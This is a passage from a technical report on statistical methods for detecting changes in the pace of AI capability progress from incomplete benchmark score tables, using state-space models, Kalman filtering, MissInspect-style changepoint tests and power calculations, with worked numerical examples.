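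The formulas give the same result however the analyst divides the gap. Two one-month steps give a level variance of 8/3 × s² and a slope variance of 2 × s², the same as one two-month step, so adding a month with no scores to the series does not change the result.

Some statistical models leave out the slope. For example, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks an AI evaluation programme across 14 batches of recordings using only a level, whose variance grows in proportion to the weeks between batches. Omitting the slope suits a quantity that drifts in no particular direction, but it is less suitable for AI capability, which rises over time.

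### From the trend to the scores

Each score of model m on benchmark b follows the equation

score(m, b) = a_b + c_b × (trend at release + u_m) + e(m, b)

The constant a_b is higher for easier benchmarks, and c_b is how much the score rises per unit of capability. The model-specific deviation is u_m, with variance σ_u², and e(m, b) is noise that affects only one score, such as luck with the particular questions. If the scores are in log odds, this is the ECI formula with noise and a time trend added. As with the ECI, the analyst has to fix the zero and the unit of the capability scale, for example by choosing a and c for one benchmark.

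The deviation u_m has no benchmark subscript because it affects all of a model's scores. The errors in the model's scores on two benchmarks therefore have covariance c₁ × c₂ × σ_u².

Each new AI model has its own deviation from the trend, whereas a change in the trend's level or slope persists. We can therefore distinguish a break from one unusually good model, after which the next scores tend to fall back to the old trend.

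The series can follow different schedules. *Dynamic Mixed Models for Irregularly Observed Time Series* uses the same approach to extract a common pesticide signal from one series of daily water samples and one of weekly samples.

### The Kalman filter by hand

The Kalman filter goes through the releases in order and repeats these steps:

1. Move the level and slope forward across the gap, and add the noise for that gap to their variances.
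2. Drop the equations for the scores that are missing.
3. Compare the remaining scores with their predictions, and move the level and slope part of the way towards them.
4. If the model has no scores at all, skip the update and keep the prediction.

The level moves by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction, called the gain, equals the variance of the predicted level divided by the variance of the prediction error. The slope's gain has the same denominator, but its numerator is the covariance between the predicted level and the predicted slope.

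This example has three invented releases, two benchmarks and one missing score. Both benchmarks have c = 1, but a is 0 for benchmark 1 and −30 for benchmark 2, which is harder.

| Release | Month | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average reading of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 23 | 54 |
| 2 | 3 | | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 72 | 40 | 71 |

Subtracting *a* from each score gives a reading of the trend, so the 30 on benchmark 2 becomes 60. The model-specific deviation has a variance of 2, and the noise in each score has a variance of 4, so a single reading has an error variance of 2 + 4 = 6. The average of two readings has an error variance of 2 + 4/2 = 4, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shared deviation. The slope variance s² is 1/12 per month.

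Suppose that before the first release, the estimated level is 50 with variance 12, and the estimated slope is 1 point a month with variance 0.25. The average reading is 54, so the prediction error is 4. The variance of this error is 12 from the level plus 4 from measurement noise, or 16, and the gain is 12/16 = 0.75. The level estimate rises by 0.75 × 4 = 3 points to 53, and its variance falls to 3. The slope estimate stays at 1 because the starting errors in level and slope were uncorrelated.

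Release 2 comes three months later, so the predicted level is 53 + 3 × 1 = 56. Its variance is 6, with 3 from the old level, 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 from the uncertain slope, and 0.75 from the noise added over the three months. The covariance between level and slope is now 1.125. Benchmark 1 has no score, so the filter uses only benchmark 2's score of 60. The prediction error is again 4, with variance 6 + 6 = 12. The level moves up by half the error to 58. The slope's gain is 1.125/12, or 0.094, so the slope rises to 1.375.

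**Release 3** comes six months later, when the predicted level is 58 + 6 × 1.375 = 66.25 and its variance has grown to 29.95. The average reading is 71, so the prediction error is 4.75, with variance 33.95. The high gain of 0.88 raises the estimated level to 70.4, and the estimated slope rises to 1.99, with a standard error of 0.56.

| Release | Predicted level | Prediction error | Variance of error | Updated level | Updated slope |
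|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 16 | 53 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 12 | 58 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 66.25 | 4.75 | 33.95 | 70.4 | 1.99 |

If release 2 had no scores, the filter would predict a level of 62 for month 9, with variance 43.5. The prediction would be the same whether the filter stopped at month 3 without updating or covered all nine months in one step.

### The likelihood and the unknown parameters

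The example took the variances and benchmark constants as given, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. The filter's prediction errors provide the likelihood for doing so. If v is a prediction error and F is its variance, then

log-likelihood = −½ × Σ (ln(2πF) + v²/F)

The v²/F term lowers the likelihood when errors are larger than the statistical model predicts, and the ln F term lowers it when the predictions are too vague. When an AI model has several scores, v becomes a list and F becomes a table of variances and covariances.

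A missing score adds no term to this sum. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models with Incomplete Data* (2022) shows that the probabilities of all the values the score could have taken add up to one, so it multiplies the likelihood by one. Leaving out the missing scores is enough if they are missing at random in Rubin's sense.

An analyst can also fill the gaps with arbitrary numbers and add an adjustment parameter for each one. *Missing observations in ARIMA models* (1999) compares this method with skipping the gaps. The ordinary likelihood for the filled series depends on the arbitrary numbers, but after a correction the two methods are equivalent.

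In *Maximum Likelihood Fitting of ARMA Models to Time Series with Missing Observations*, Jones (1980) used a state-space form to calculate the likelihood of stationary series (those with no lasting trend) that have gaps. In 1984, Harvey and Pierse extended the method to series with trends, although their version could not handle gaps near the start or end. That restriction would have ruled out most AI benchmarks, but later methods removed it.

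Shumway and Stoffer (1982), in *An approach to time series smoothing and forecasting using the EM algorithm*, provided a simple way to estimate the parameters. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden trend and estimating the parameters:

1. Choose starting values for the parameters.
2. Run the Kalman filter forwards and then a smoother backwards, so that the estimate for each date uses both earlier and later scores.
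3. Re-estimate each benchmark's constants by a regression on the models that have a score on it, and re-estimate the variances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood.

The regression has to allow for uncertainty about capability. Let θ̂ be the smoothed estimate of a model's capability, including its deviation, and V the variance of that estimate. Then

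c_b = Σ (y − ȳ)(θ̂ − θ̄) / Σ ((θ̂ − θ̄)² + V)

where y is a score on benchmark b, ȳ and θ̄ are averages, and both sums cover only the models with a score on b. Leaving out V would treat the estimated capabilities as exact. It would also make the noise look too small: if c_b is 1, V is 1 for every model and the squared residuals average 3, the correct estimate of the noise variance is 4.

Bańbura and Modugno (2014) adapted the EM algorithm to factor models with any pattern of missing data. In these models, a few hidden trends drive many series. Their version also treats the missing scores as hidden variables to estimate. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models with Incomplete Data* finds this unnecessary when the noise terms of different series are independent. Barigozzi and Trapin (2025), in *Quasi maximum likelihood estimation of high-dimensional approximate dynamic matrix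 factor models*, extend the approach to data that form a table at each date. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of dates and both dimensions of the table grow without limit, but a frontier series of 17 models is far from meeting those conditions.

### Adding a slope change

To test for a slope change at date τ, the analyst adds an unknown amount δ to the slope from τ onwards. By a later date t, this has raised the level by δ × (t − τ), as in the bent line that least squares fits. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood:

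LR(τ) = 2 × (log-likelihood with the break − log-likelihood without it)

If the variances are known, LR(τ) is the square of the ratio of the estimated δ to its standard error. *Detecting shocks* (Atkinson, Koopman and Shephard, 1997) describes an efficient way to calculate it. The analyst runs the filter on the data and on the pattern that a break of size 1 would produce, then regresses the first set of prediction errors on the second.

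In the example above, a break at month 3 affects only release 3, raising its level by 6δ. The prediction error of 4.75 gives an estimate for δ of 4.75/6, or 0.79 points a month. The standard error is √33.95/6, or 0.97, so the estimate is 0.82 standard errors from zero.

A break at month 0 would raise the level by 3δ at release 2 and 9δ at release 3. The update at release 2 already raises the prediction for release 3 by 3.19δ, so only the remaining 5.81δ appears in the prediction error at release 3. Combining both releases gives an estimate for δ of 1.04 points a month, which is 1.37 standard errors from zero. Neither date reaches even 1.96, the threshold for a single date fixed in advance.

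The search over dates needs a higher threshold, which the analyst can find by simulation. The analyst fits the state-space model without a break and uses it to generate artificial tables of scores with the same release dates and filled cells as the real table. For each artificial table, the analyst re-estimates the parameters and records the largest LR(τ). The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the value that the largest LR(τ) exceeds in 5% of these tables.

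An analyst who uses an information criterion still has to allow for the search over break dates. Pelagatti and colleagues point out that the BIC penalizes the number of breaks but not the choice of their positions, so the gain in fit from searching counts as evidence for a break. With 17 releases, the penalty for one extra parameter is ln 17, or 2.8, whether the analyst fixed the date beforehand or picked the best of the 16 gaps between releases. The extended BIC that Pelagatti and colleagues use adds 2 × ξ × ln 16, or 5.5 × ξ, for one break, where ξ is a constant between 0 and 1 that they choose by simulation.

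### Prediction errors and smoothed shocks

An analyst can also fit a model without a break and look for signs of one in its prediction errors. Dividing each error by its standard deviation gives 1.00, 1.15 and 0.82 in the example. If the model is correct and its parameters are known, these standardised errors are independent and have a variance of 1. After the pace of progress rises, they tend to be positive for several releases, until the estimated slope catches up. Each prediction uses only earlier data, so this method suits live monitoring.

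Single outliers can make the errors hard to interpret. Atkinson, Koopman and Shephard analysed 72 quarterly figures for US exports to Latin America, which contained two unusually low readings. Each low reading pulled the estimated trend down, so the next normal reading looked unusually high. The largest standardised error in the series came one quarter after the second low reading. A disappointing AI model could similarly make an ordinary successor look like a surge.

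Harvey and Koopman (1992), in *Diagnostic Checking of Unobserved-Components Time Series Models*, proposed examining the smoothed shocks instead. These are estimates, based on the whole series, of the noise added to the level, the slope and the individual readings on each date. A large shock suggests an outlier if it affects a reading, or a lasting jump if it affects the level.

Koopman (1992), in *Diagnostic checking and Intra-daily effects in Time series models*, tested this on simulated series of 150 readings, each with either an outlier or a jump in level of five standard deviations. Tests on the reading shocks detected outliers more often than tests on the prediction errors did, and tests on the level shocks were better at detecting jumps.

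Slope changes are harder to find this way. Smoothed shocks are correlated over time even when the statistical model is correct, and the correlation is strongest for the slope. In Koopman's analysis of British coal consumption, neighbouring slope shocks have a theoretical correlation of 0.98. A break in the slope therefore spreads over many estimated shocks, and Koopman expects the tests to have rather low power.

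The estimated shocks can also mix different causes. Pagan and Robinson (2022), in *Excess shocks can limit the economic interpretation*, show that when a statistical model has more shocks than observed series, the estimated shocks are correlated with each other. The equation for AI scores always has more shocks than observed series, because it includes noise in every score, a deviation for each AI model and shocks to the trend. Part of an apparent shock to the slope may therefore be one AI model's deviation.

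de Jong and Penzer, in *Diagnosing shocks in time series* (1998), turned the search for shocks into a formal test at every date. SAS's *The SSM Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program, explains how it works. The program adds a term that changes one element of the state on one date, such as the slope, and estimates the size of the change. A single run of the filter and smoother gives the estimates for all dates.

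This shortcut keeps the variances estimated without a break. A real break inflates those variances, which makes the break look less unusual. Atkinson, Koopman and Shephard therefore adjust the variances at each candidate date. In the export data, allowing for the two low readings reduced the estimated standard deviation of the noise by about 40%. A practical compromise is to use the shortcut to find promising dates and then refit the whole state-space model at each.

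### Why testing the smoothed trend is wrong

Smoothing produces a value for every day, but these values all come from the same few readings. Running an ordinary changepoint test on the smoothed curve therefore inflates the sample size, just as testing linearly interpolated values does.

Smoothing also creates long runs of similar changes. Suppose a trend has a level but no slope, and its monthly shocks have a hundredth of the variance of the measurement noise. The true monthly changes are independent, but according to Koopman's calculations, the changes in the smoothed trend have a correlation of 0.90 from one month to the next and 0.55 six months apart. A test that assumes independent errors would often detect a false break in such a run.

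The smoother can also hide a real break. Pelagatti and colleagues note that a smoothing spline spreads a jump over several readings. If the analyst loosens the curve enough to follow the jump, the curve also starts to follow noise elsewhere. The analyst therefore has to include the break in the statistical model before fitting it, so that they can compare the likelihood of the observed scores with and without the break.

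### How freely should the slope drift?

The slope variance s² strongly affects the result, because a drifting slope can explain the same data as a break. The table shows results of the test for a break at month 3 with three values of s².

| s² per month | Estimated slope change | Standard error | Change in standard errors | Log-likelihood without a break, compared with s² = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
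| 0 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| 1/12 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 1.44 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

With more slope noise, the trend bends towards the later scores even without a break, and a given change in slope is less surprising. The evidence for a break falls by almost three-quarters from the top row to the bottom.

Setting s² to zero has the opposite problem, because it makes gradual curvature look like a break. For example, the noiseless readings 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 accelerate steadily and contain no break. The squared errors around the best straight line total 84, but allowing the line to bend in the middle reduces the total to 6.5. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the estimated bend would be 8.8 standard errors from zero.

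Three releases provide little information about s². The three log-likelihoods in the last column of the table differ by at most 0.20, whereas rejecting a value of one parameter at the 5% level usually takes a difference of about 1.9. More releases would help, but it might take many. Atkinson, Koopman and Shephard found the slope variance poorly determined even with 72 quarterly readings.

More benchmarks would reduce the noise in each model's estimated capability, but they would not solve this problem, because s² depends on how the pace changes from one release to the next. Separating drift from model-specific deviations also requires releases close together, so that the trend has little time to move between them.

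A Bayesian analysis can average over plausible values of s² instead of choosing one, but the analyst has to say in advance how much the pace normally drifts. This assumption is easiest to judge over a year. For example, if s² is 1/12 per month, the change in pace over a year has a standard deviation of 1 point a month. With only a few releases, the assumption will strongly influence the answer, so the analyst should report the test for several values.

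If a break is significant only when s² is zero, the data may still show that progress became faster, but not that it changed on a particular date. Comparing the estimated slopes in two periods can show whether the pace has risen, but identifying the effect of a particular training method requires evidence of an abrupt change.

As a compromise for handling jumps, Pelagatti and colleagues artificially lengthen a few of the gaps, so that the trend can move a long way there and stay smooth elsewhere. In simulations, their method reconstructed the true curve more accurately than an established spline method with explicit jumps, but it produced more false alarms.

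### Scores near 0% or 100%

The standard Kalman filter assumes scores rise linearly with capability, so it can predict an impossible score such as 105%. Converting scores to log odds prevents this, but it magnifies noise near 0% and 100% and is undefined at exactly those scores.

The extended Kalman filter keeps the original scores and replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line that touches it at the predicted score. This works for small errors in the middle of the scale but can be badly wrong near the top. For example, if a benchmark has an ECI-style slope of 0.1 and a model predicted to score 95% gets 99%, the extra 4 percentage points correspond to 16.5 points of capability on the curve but only 8.4 on the straight line. Strong new models on nearly saturated benchmarks would therefore look weaker than they are, which could hide an acceleration.

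Simulation-based methods can use the exact curve, but they need more computing and can have numerical problems when releases are close together. *Bayesian Inference for State Space Models using Block and Correlated Pseudo Marginal* (2016) tests such methods on the same level-and-slope trend, with gaps of 1/500 of a time unit. It leaves out the variant that uses gradients, because that variant inverts the covariance for each gap, and the inverse has such large values that the calculation becomes unstable. The Kalman filter does not need this inverse. If two models come out on the same day, it updates twice without moving the trend in between.

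### Gaps that depend on the missing score

Skipping a missing score is correct only if the fact that it is missing gives no further information about its value. Suppose the developer of release 2 ran benchmark 1, got 52 and left that score out of the announcement. With both readings, 52 and 60, the average would have been 56, the same as the predicted level. The level would have stayed at 56 and the slope at 1, instead of rising to 58 and 1.375.

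The usual remedy is to add an equation for the probability that a developer publishes a score, which might rise with the score. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients leave a study because their health is getting worse, and they often analyse the health readings and the departures together. The analyst cannot tell from the table how strong the selection is, but can try several strengths and report how strong it would have to be to explain the break.

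### Estimating capabilities first or fitting everything together

The equation for the scores contains both a capability scale and a time trend. An analyst can estimate them together in one stage, or estimate the capabilities first and then fit a trend to them. Most published analyses of AI progress use two stages. Ho and colleagues estimated capability scores and then fitted a rate of progress to them. METR estimates each model's time horizon and then regresses its logarithm on the release date.

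The main advantage of estimating capabilities first and fitting the trend second is that assumptions about the trend cannot affect the capability estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR estimates time horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth in its graph comes from the data. The two-stage approach is also simpler, and other researchers can reuse the capability estimates.

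The disadvantage is that the second stage often ignores the errors from the first. *Reliability of AI Agents* partly avoids this. It first estimates the average rating of each batch after adjusting for differences between human raters, then fits the trend using the full covariance of the errors in those averages. However, its break test uses only the variances of those errors, so it ignores that batches share some of them.

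With a few dozen models, including the full covariance in a break test is easy. If Σ is the covariance of the errors in the estimated capabilities, the total covariance is

covariance = trend noise + σ_u² for each model + Σ

For the ECI, the analyst can calculate Σ from the posterior draws. A generalised least-squares regression, which accounts for correlated errors, then estimates the slope change and its standard error. For 17 models, Σ is only a 17 × 17 matrix.

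Some analysts adjust the capability estimates before the second stage, which can hide a break. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) moves each estimate towards an average or a trend, adjusting less certain estimates more. This suits its purpose of comparing prices at a given level of capability. But suppose true capabilities vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points and the estimates have a standard error of 3. Each estimate then keeps 16/25 of its distance from the trend. If the trend has no break, a real jump of 5 points shrinks to 3.2.

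A one-stage fit automatically carries all the uncertainty into the test. *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models* (2019) studies this approach for economic data, using the EM algorithm to estimate the hidden trends and each series' response to them together.

The choice between a two-stage and a joint fit can change a conclusion even when it barely changes the estimate. *When Method Choice Changes Statistical Inference* (2026) analysed an HIV trial both ways and got similar estimates of the link between the assigned drug and deaths. The two-stage confidence interval narrowly excluded a zero effect, while the joint interval included it. The two analyses also used the patients' immune-cell counts differently, so the number of stages may not explain the whole difference.

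A joint fit has its own danger, because the assumed trend can determine the capability scale. Suppose all models released before 2025 have scores only on benchmark 1, and all later models only on benchmark 2, so the table is disconnected. A joint fit would set the relative difficulty of the two benchmarks so that the trend continues smoothly across the boundary. If capability had jumped by 10 points at that date, the fit would estimate benchmark 2 to be 10 points easier than it is.

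*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from 2026, fits task difficulty, model ability and the time trend together. With a straight trend in ability, it finds that time horizons double every 4.3 months, close to METR's two-stage estimate. But three curved trends fit about equally well and give different forecasts. The 95% interval for reaching a time horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight trend, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the human working times for the tasks as known.

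Korenblit then added a slope change to this kind of joint fit. The best-fitting date for the change was early 2024, when the slope rose more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. Yet the bent trend fitted only slightly better than the straight one, and Korenblit describes the evidence as leaning toward a break rather than clearly favoring one. An estimated slope change can therefore be large even when the data support it only weakly.

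## Can a joint test run directly on the incomplete table?

Some changepoint methods compare whichever values exist before and after each candidate date, so they don't need a state-space model's equations for the trend and each benchmark. They were designed for data such as ocean sediments and network traffic, which mostly fluctuate around a stable level until something changes.

*High-dimensional changepoint estimation with heterogeneous missingness* (Follain, Wang and Samworth, 2021) introduced MissInspect, the best-studied of these methods for a shared change in level. MissInspect calculates a statistic for each series at each candidate date, then looks for the combination of series in which a break stands out most.

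### Comparing the scores that exist

Suppose a series has L observed values up to the candidate date and R after it, with N = L + R. The statistic, called MissCUSUM, is

M(τ) = √(L × R / N) × (mean of observed values after − mean of observed values before)

The statistic is zero if either side of the break has no values. If nothing is missing, it is the ordinary CUSUM before dividing by the noise's standard deviation, which is 1 in this invented example. Each row gives the statistics for a break just after that row's date.

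| Date | Series A | Series B | Series C | M for A | M for B | M for C | A and B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | 2.31 | 0 | 0 | 1.63 |
| 2 | | 20 | | 2.31 | 2.60 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 11 | | | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0 | 3.96 |
| 4 | | 21 | | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0 | 4.60 |
| 5 | | 25 | 40 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 14 | | | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 13 | | 41 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.41 | 0.61 |
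| 8 | | 23 | 40 | | | | |

Series A has no values on dates 4 and 5, so its statistic is the same for a break after date 3, 4 or 5. Series B has values on both dates, and its statistic peaks for a break after date 4. Adding the two statistics and dividing by √2 gives a single peak of 4.60, also for a break after date 4. Series C starts on date 5, so it can't be used to test for a break after date 4.

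The side of the break with fewer scores limits the statistic, so a long history adds little evidence about a recent break. With two scores on each side, a benchmark's factor √(L × R / N) is 1.00. With 40 scores before the break and two after, it is 1.38, and adding more older scores could not raise it above 1.41.

### Choosing the weights

The second step searches for the weights as follows:

1. Start with the weights that best capture the main shared pattern in the table of MissCUSUM statistics.
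2. Combine the series with these weights, which gives one value per candidate date.
3. Score each series by how closely its own statistics follow this combined curve.
4. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, so that series with low scores drop out.
5. Rescale the scores, use them as the new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The estimated break is the date where the combined curve is furthest from zero. Weights can be negative, so a series that falls at the break can reinforce one that rises.

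If the series are independent and equally noisy, the ideal weight for each is the size of its jump times the square root of the share of its values that are observed. If two benchmarks both jump by 3 points, but one has scores on 64% of the dates and the other on 16%, the first should get twice the weight.

### How strong must the change be?

The main theorem says that the difficulty of dating a break depends on a weighted signal:

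weighted signal = sum over all series of (jump² × share of values observed)

A 4-point jump in a series with 10% of its values observed contributes 1.6, slightly less than the 2.0 from a 2-point jump in a series with 50% observed. Halving a jump reduces its contribution as much as losing three-quarters of the values. Missing values in a series that does not change have almost no effect, which Follain and colleagues also found in simulations.

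With high probability, the error in the estimated date, counted in time points, is at most a constant times

log(number of series × number of dates) × (noise variance + largest jump²) / weighted signal

The rate depends on the largest jump because gaps can hide the date of a break even without noise. Follain and colleagues also prove that, when the jumps are similar in size, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

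The theorem assumes that within each series, every value has the same probability of being observed, whatever the value is. It also requires more data than is available. To detect a break that ten benchmarks share halfway through the record, a table as large as Ho and colleagues' would need about 350 scores per benchmark, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, but their table averages 35. MissInspect might still work on such a table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

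### Simulations and ocean sediments

Follain and colleagues simulated 2,000 series over 1,200 time points, with a jump after time point 400, and compared MissInspect with three alternatives. The first fills the gaps by matrix completion, which assumes that a few shared patterns explain all the data. The second fills them with the average on each side of the estimated break, re-estimates the break and repeats. The third adds up the squared MissCUSUM statistics without choosing weights. The table shows the average error in the estimated break date, in time points, when the squared jumps add up to 4.

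| Average share observed | Series that jump | MissInspect | Matrix completion | Repeated averages | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 36.5 | 304.8 | 147.7 | 139.8 |
| 10% | 44 | 66.9 | 404.5 | 133.7 | 118.3 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 121.2 | 457.3 | 138.9 | 137.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 44.8 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 44 | 2.3 | 174.2 | 41.8 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 6.7 | 338.6 | 40.6 | 6.8 |

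Matrix completion did worst in all but one of these settings. Repeated averaging tends to stay at its current guess of the break date, because filling the gaps on each side with that side's average reinforces the guess. The sum of squares matched MissInspect only when every series jumped and half the values were present. When the jumps were half as large and only 10% of values were present, even MissInspect missed the date by 142 to 186 time points on average.

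The real-data example is closer to AI scores in its share of empty cells. It uses carbon measurements from 16 cores drilled from the ocean floor, with 7,369 measurements at 6,295 distinct times, so about 93% of the cells are empty. The strongest break was 6.13 million years ago. Earlier research had also found a rapid change in ocean currents at that time. The example shows that means can be compared even when dates are irregular, since each date can have its own column. But each core has about 460 measurements, far more than any AI benchmark in Ho and colleagues' table.

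### Turning the estimated date into a test

MissInspect returns a date even when there is no break, and it does not provide a p-value. *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection for Partially Observed High-Dimensional Data* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added a p-value by shuffling the dates 300 times and recalculating the statistic each time. Shuffling keeps all the values from one date together, so it preserves the dependence between series.

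They then compared MissInspect with their own test, gMiss, on 200 dates, with each series having between 50% and 90% of its values on average. With 100 series and normally distributed noise, the power to detect a jump was 92% for MissInspect and 90.5% for gMiss. With heavy-tailed noise, which produces more extreme values, the power was 14.5% for MissInspect and 68% for gMiss. This difference could matter for AI data if a few models are far better or worse than others of their time. MissInspect has its largest advantage when few series change, but in this comparison every series jumped by the same amount.

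gMiss links dates that have similar values and looks for a split with unusually many links within one or both sides. It fills gaps from nearby dates for one part of the statistic, but repeats the filling after every shuffle. When Liu and Chen filled the gaps only once and then ran standard tests, the false-alarm rate was between 29% and 100% instead of 5%.

gMiss also treats the observation pattern as part of the data. A change in which cells are filled can therefore trigger an alarm even if the values behave as before. In a score table, the arrival of several new benchmarks could look like a break.

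### Other methods for incomplete series

The MissCP software package, documented in *Change Point Detection with Missing Values* (Liu and Safikhani, 2024), looks for several jumps at once. It divides the record into blocks of dates, fills the gaps within each block, and finds candidate breaks by penalising changes between blocks. It then refills the gaps using only the dates between neighbouring candidates and removes the candidates that add little. The manual's example has 1,000 dates and 50 series, with 30% of the values missing completely at random. Each block in that example contains 30 dates, more than the 17 in Epoch AI's whole frontier series.

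In *Change point detection for graphical models in the presence of missing values*, Londschien, Kovács and Bühlmann (2019) look for changes in how series relate to each other. At each candidate date, they measure how much the likelihood of the observed values improves if the means and covariances can differ before and after that date. They propose three imputation-like methods for handling missing values. Estimating covariances for 38 benchmarks takes a lot of data because there are 703 pairs.

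*Change-point detection for high-dimensional time series with missing data* (Xie, Huang and Willett, 2012) presents a method that allows the normal pattern to change over time. The method assumes that the complete data lie near a surface with few dimensions, and it updates its estimate of that surface with each new partial reading. It raises an alarm if readings suddenly move away from the surface. In simulations, it tracked a slowly changing surface in 100 series with 40% of the values missing.

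This is the only method here designed for drifting data, but it suits jumps better than slope changes. The surface estimate can gradually adapt to a new pace of progress, so the readings may never be far enough from it to raise an alarm. The method also needs a training period. In the experiments, the weight on old readings fell by 5% to 20% with each new one, which corresponds to a memory of about 5 to 20 readings, roughly the length of the entire frontier series.

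### A steady trend looks like a break

If a benchmark's scores rise at a constant rate, the MissCUSUM statistic, divided by the noise, is

√(L × R / N) × monthly gain × (average date after − average date before) / σ

Suppose scores rise by 1 point a month, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, and a benchmark has three scores on each side of the candidate date. If the average dates of the two groups of scores are 12 months apart, the statistic is √(9/6) × 12 / 4, or 3.67, even though the pace never changed. Combining ten such benchmarks with independent noise gives 11.6.

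The false break also has a misleading date. When scores are evenly spaced, the test statistic for a steady trend is largest halfway through a benchmark's period of use. If evaluators used most benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, the joint test would tend to report a break around the start of 2024. Shuffling the dates would not correct this, because the shuffled tables have no trend, so the resulting threshold would be much too low.

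A second difficulty is that the model-specific deviation correlates the noise across benchmarks, while MissInspect's basic version assumes independent noise across series. Gaps reduce this correlation, because two benchmarks share a model's deviation only if the model has scores on both. If evaluators filled a fifth of the cells at random, a correlation of 0.5 between a model's scores on two benchmarks would produce a correlation of about 0.1 between the benchmarks' MissCUSUM statistics. In practice the overlap is larger, because evaluators run many of the same benchmarks on models from the same period.

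### Benchmarks that enter, leave or saturate

Follain and colleagues point out that dating a break can be impossible if none of the series that change has values both before and after it. For a break at the start of 2024, the many benchmarks introduced since then can help date it only if someone has tested models from before 2024 on them.

When values are missing because of how large or small they are, a break can shrink without disappearing. Follain and colleagues give the example of a series that loses every value above 1. Suppose its noise has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean jumps from 0 to 1. The average of the remaining values rises from −0.29 to 0.20, an increase of about half the true jump, and the share of values that remain falls from 84% to 50%. Something similar would happen if developers stopped reporting a benchmark for models that score near its maximum.

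### What does removing the trend cost?

Two ways to use these methods on AI data each lose much of the evidence. One is to subtract a fitted straight line from each series and test the residuals. The other is to test the gains per month, the differencing shortcut that Fearnhead and Grose advise against.

The table uses an example with 25 monthly readings and a noise standard deviation of 1, in which the pace doubles from 1 to 2 points a month at the middle reading. It shows the expected size of each statistic in standard errors, assuming the noise level is known.

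| Method | Statistic at the true break | Where the statistic is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a bent line | 9.04 | At the true break |
| Subtract a straight line, then compare means | 0.62 | After readings 5 and 20, at 4.70 |
| Compare average monthly gains, with correct standard errors | 4.90 | At the true break |
| Compare average monthly gains as if independent | 1.73 | At the true break |

Subtracting a straight line leaves residuals that are high at both ends and low in the middle. Their averages before and after the true break are almost equal, so a test for a jump would place the break near one of the ends instead.

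Using monthly gains locates the break correctly but makes it harder to detect. Neighbouring gains share a reading, so an unusually high score raises one gain and lowers the next. A standard test for a change in mean does not account for this dependence and gives a statistic of only 1.73, below even the threshold for a break date fixed in advance. Accounting for it raises the statistic to 4.90, still little more than half the bent-line result. The average gain over a period depends only on its first and last readings, not on those in between.

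Irregular releases make gains per month even noisier. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the monthly gain between two models has a standard error of 2.83 points when they come out one month apart, but 0.47 points when they come out six months apart. MissCUSUM would weight both gains equally, although the second is 36 times as informative.

A better adaptation would keep MissInspect's search for weights but replace its comparison of means with a bent line fitted to each benchmark's observed scores at their actual release dates. The statistic would be set to zero wherever those scores could not determine a bend. This would allow for steady progress without filling any gaps in the table.

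Follain and colleagues' proofs don't cover this version, so the analyst would have to set the threshold by simulating tables with the real observation pattern, a steady trend and model-specific deviations. Benchmarks with scores on only one side of a candidate date would still contribute nothing unless the analyst connected them to older benchmarks through a common capability scale.

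## How does each choice change the false-alarm rate and the power?

A slope change is easiest to detect in the middle of a long record with many precisely measured models. For n evenly spaced readings with independent errors,

z² = n × d² × T² × a³(1 − a)³ / (3s²)

Here d is the slope change, T is the length of the record in years, a is the fraction of the record before the break, and s is the standard deviation of the readings around the trend. The result, z, is the expected size of the slope change in standard errors when the analyst knows the break date.

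Epoch AI's frontier series provides realistic inputs for a power calculation. It has 17 models over about four years, and its slope changes by 7.1 ECI points a year. For a break in the middle, the expected z is about 8.5/s, where s is the residual standard deviation in ECI points. The published fit statistics imply that s is about 3, so z is about 2.8. With a threshold of 1.96, the power would be about 80%.

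### Where the break lies

The term a³(1 − a)³ shrinks quickly towards either end of the record. The last column of this table uses a threshold of 2.51, which allows for an unknown break date.

| Share of record before the break | Expected z for a change of 7.1 points a year | Slope change needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 8.4 points a year |
| 75% | 1.8 | 13 points a year |
| 90% | 0.6 | 39 points a year |

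Moving the break from the middle to the start of the last tenth cuts z by a factor of 4.6. With a break that late, progress that had been running at 8.3 points a year would have to speed up almost sixfold for the test to have 80% power. Early breaks are equally hard to detect. Epoch AI notes this problem for its index based on WeirdML, which has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

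Waiting increases power more than testing more models from the same period. If releases continue at the same rate, doubling the length of the record also doubles the number of models, so z² grows eightfold for a break at the same relative position. Doubling the number of models within the same period only doubles z².

For a recent break after a long, steady record, the formula simplifies to

z² ≈ r × d² × t³ / (3s²)

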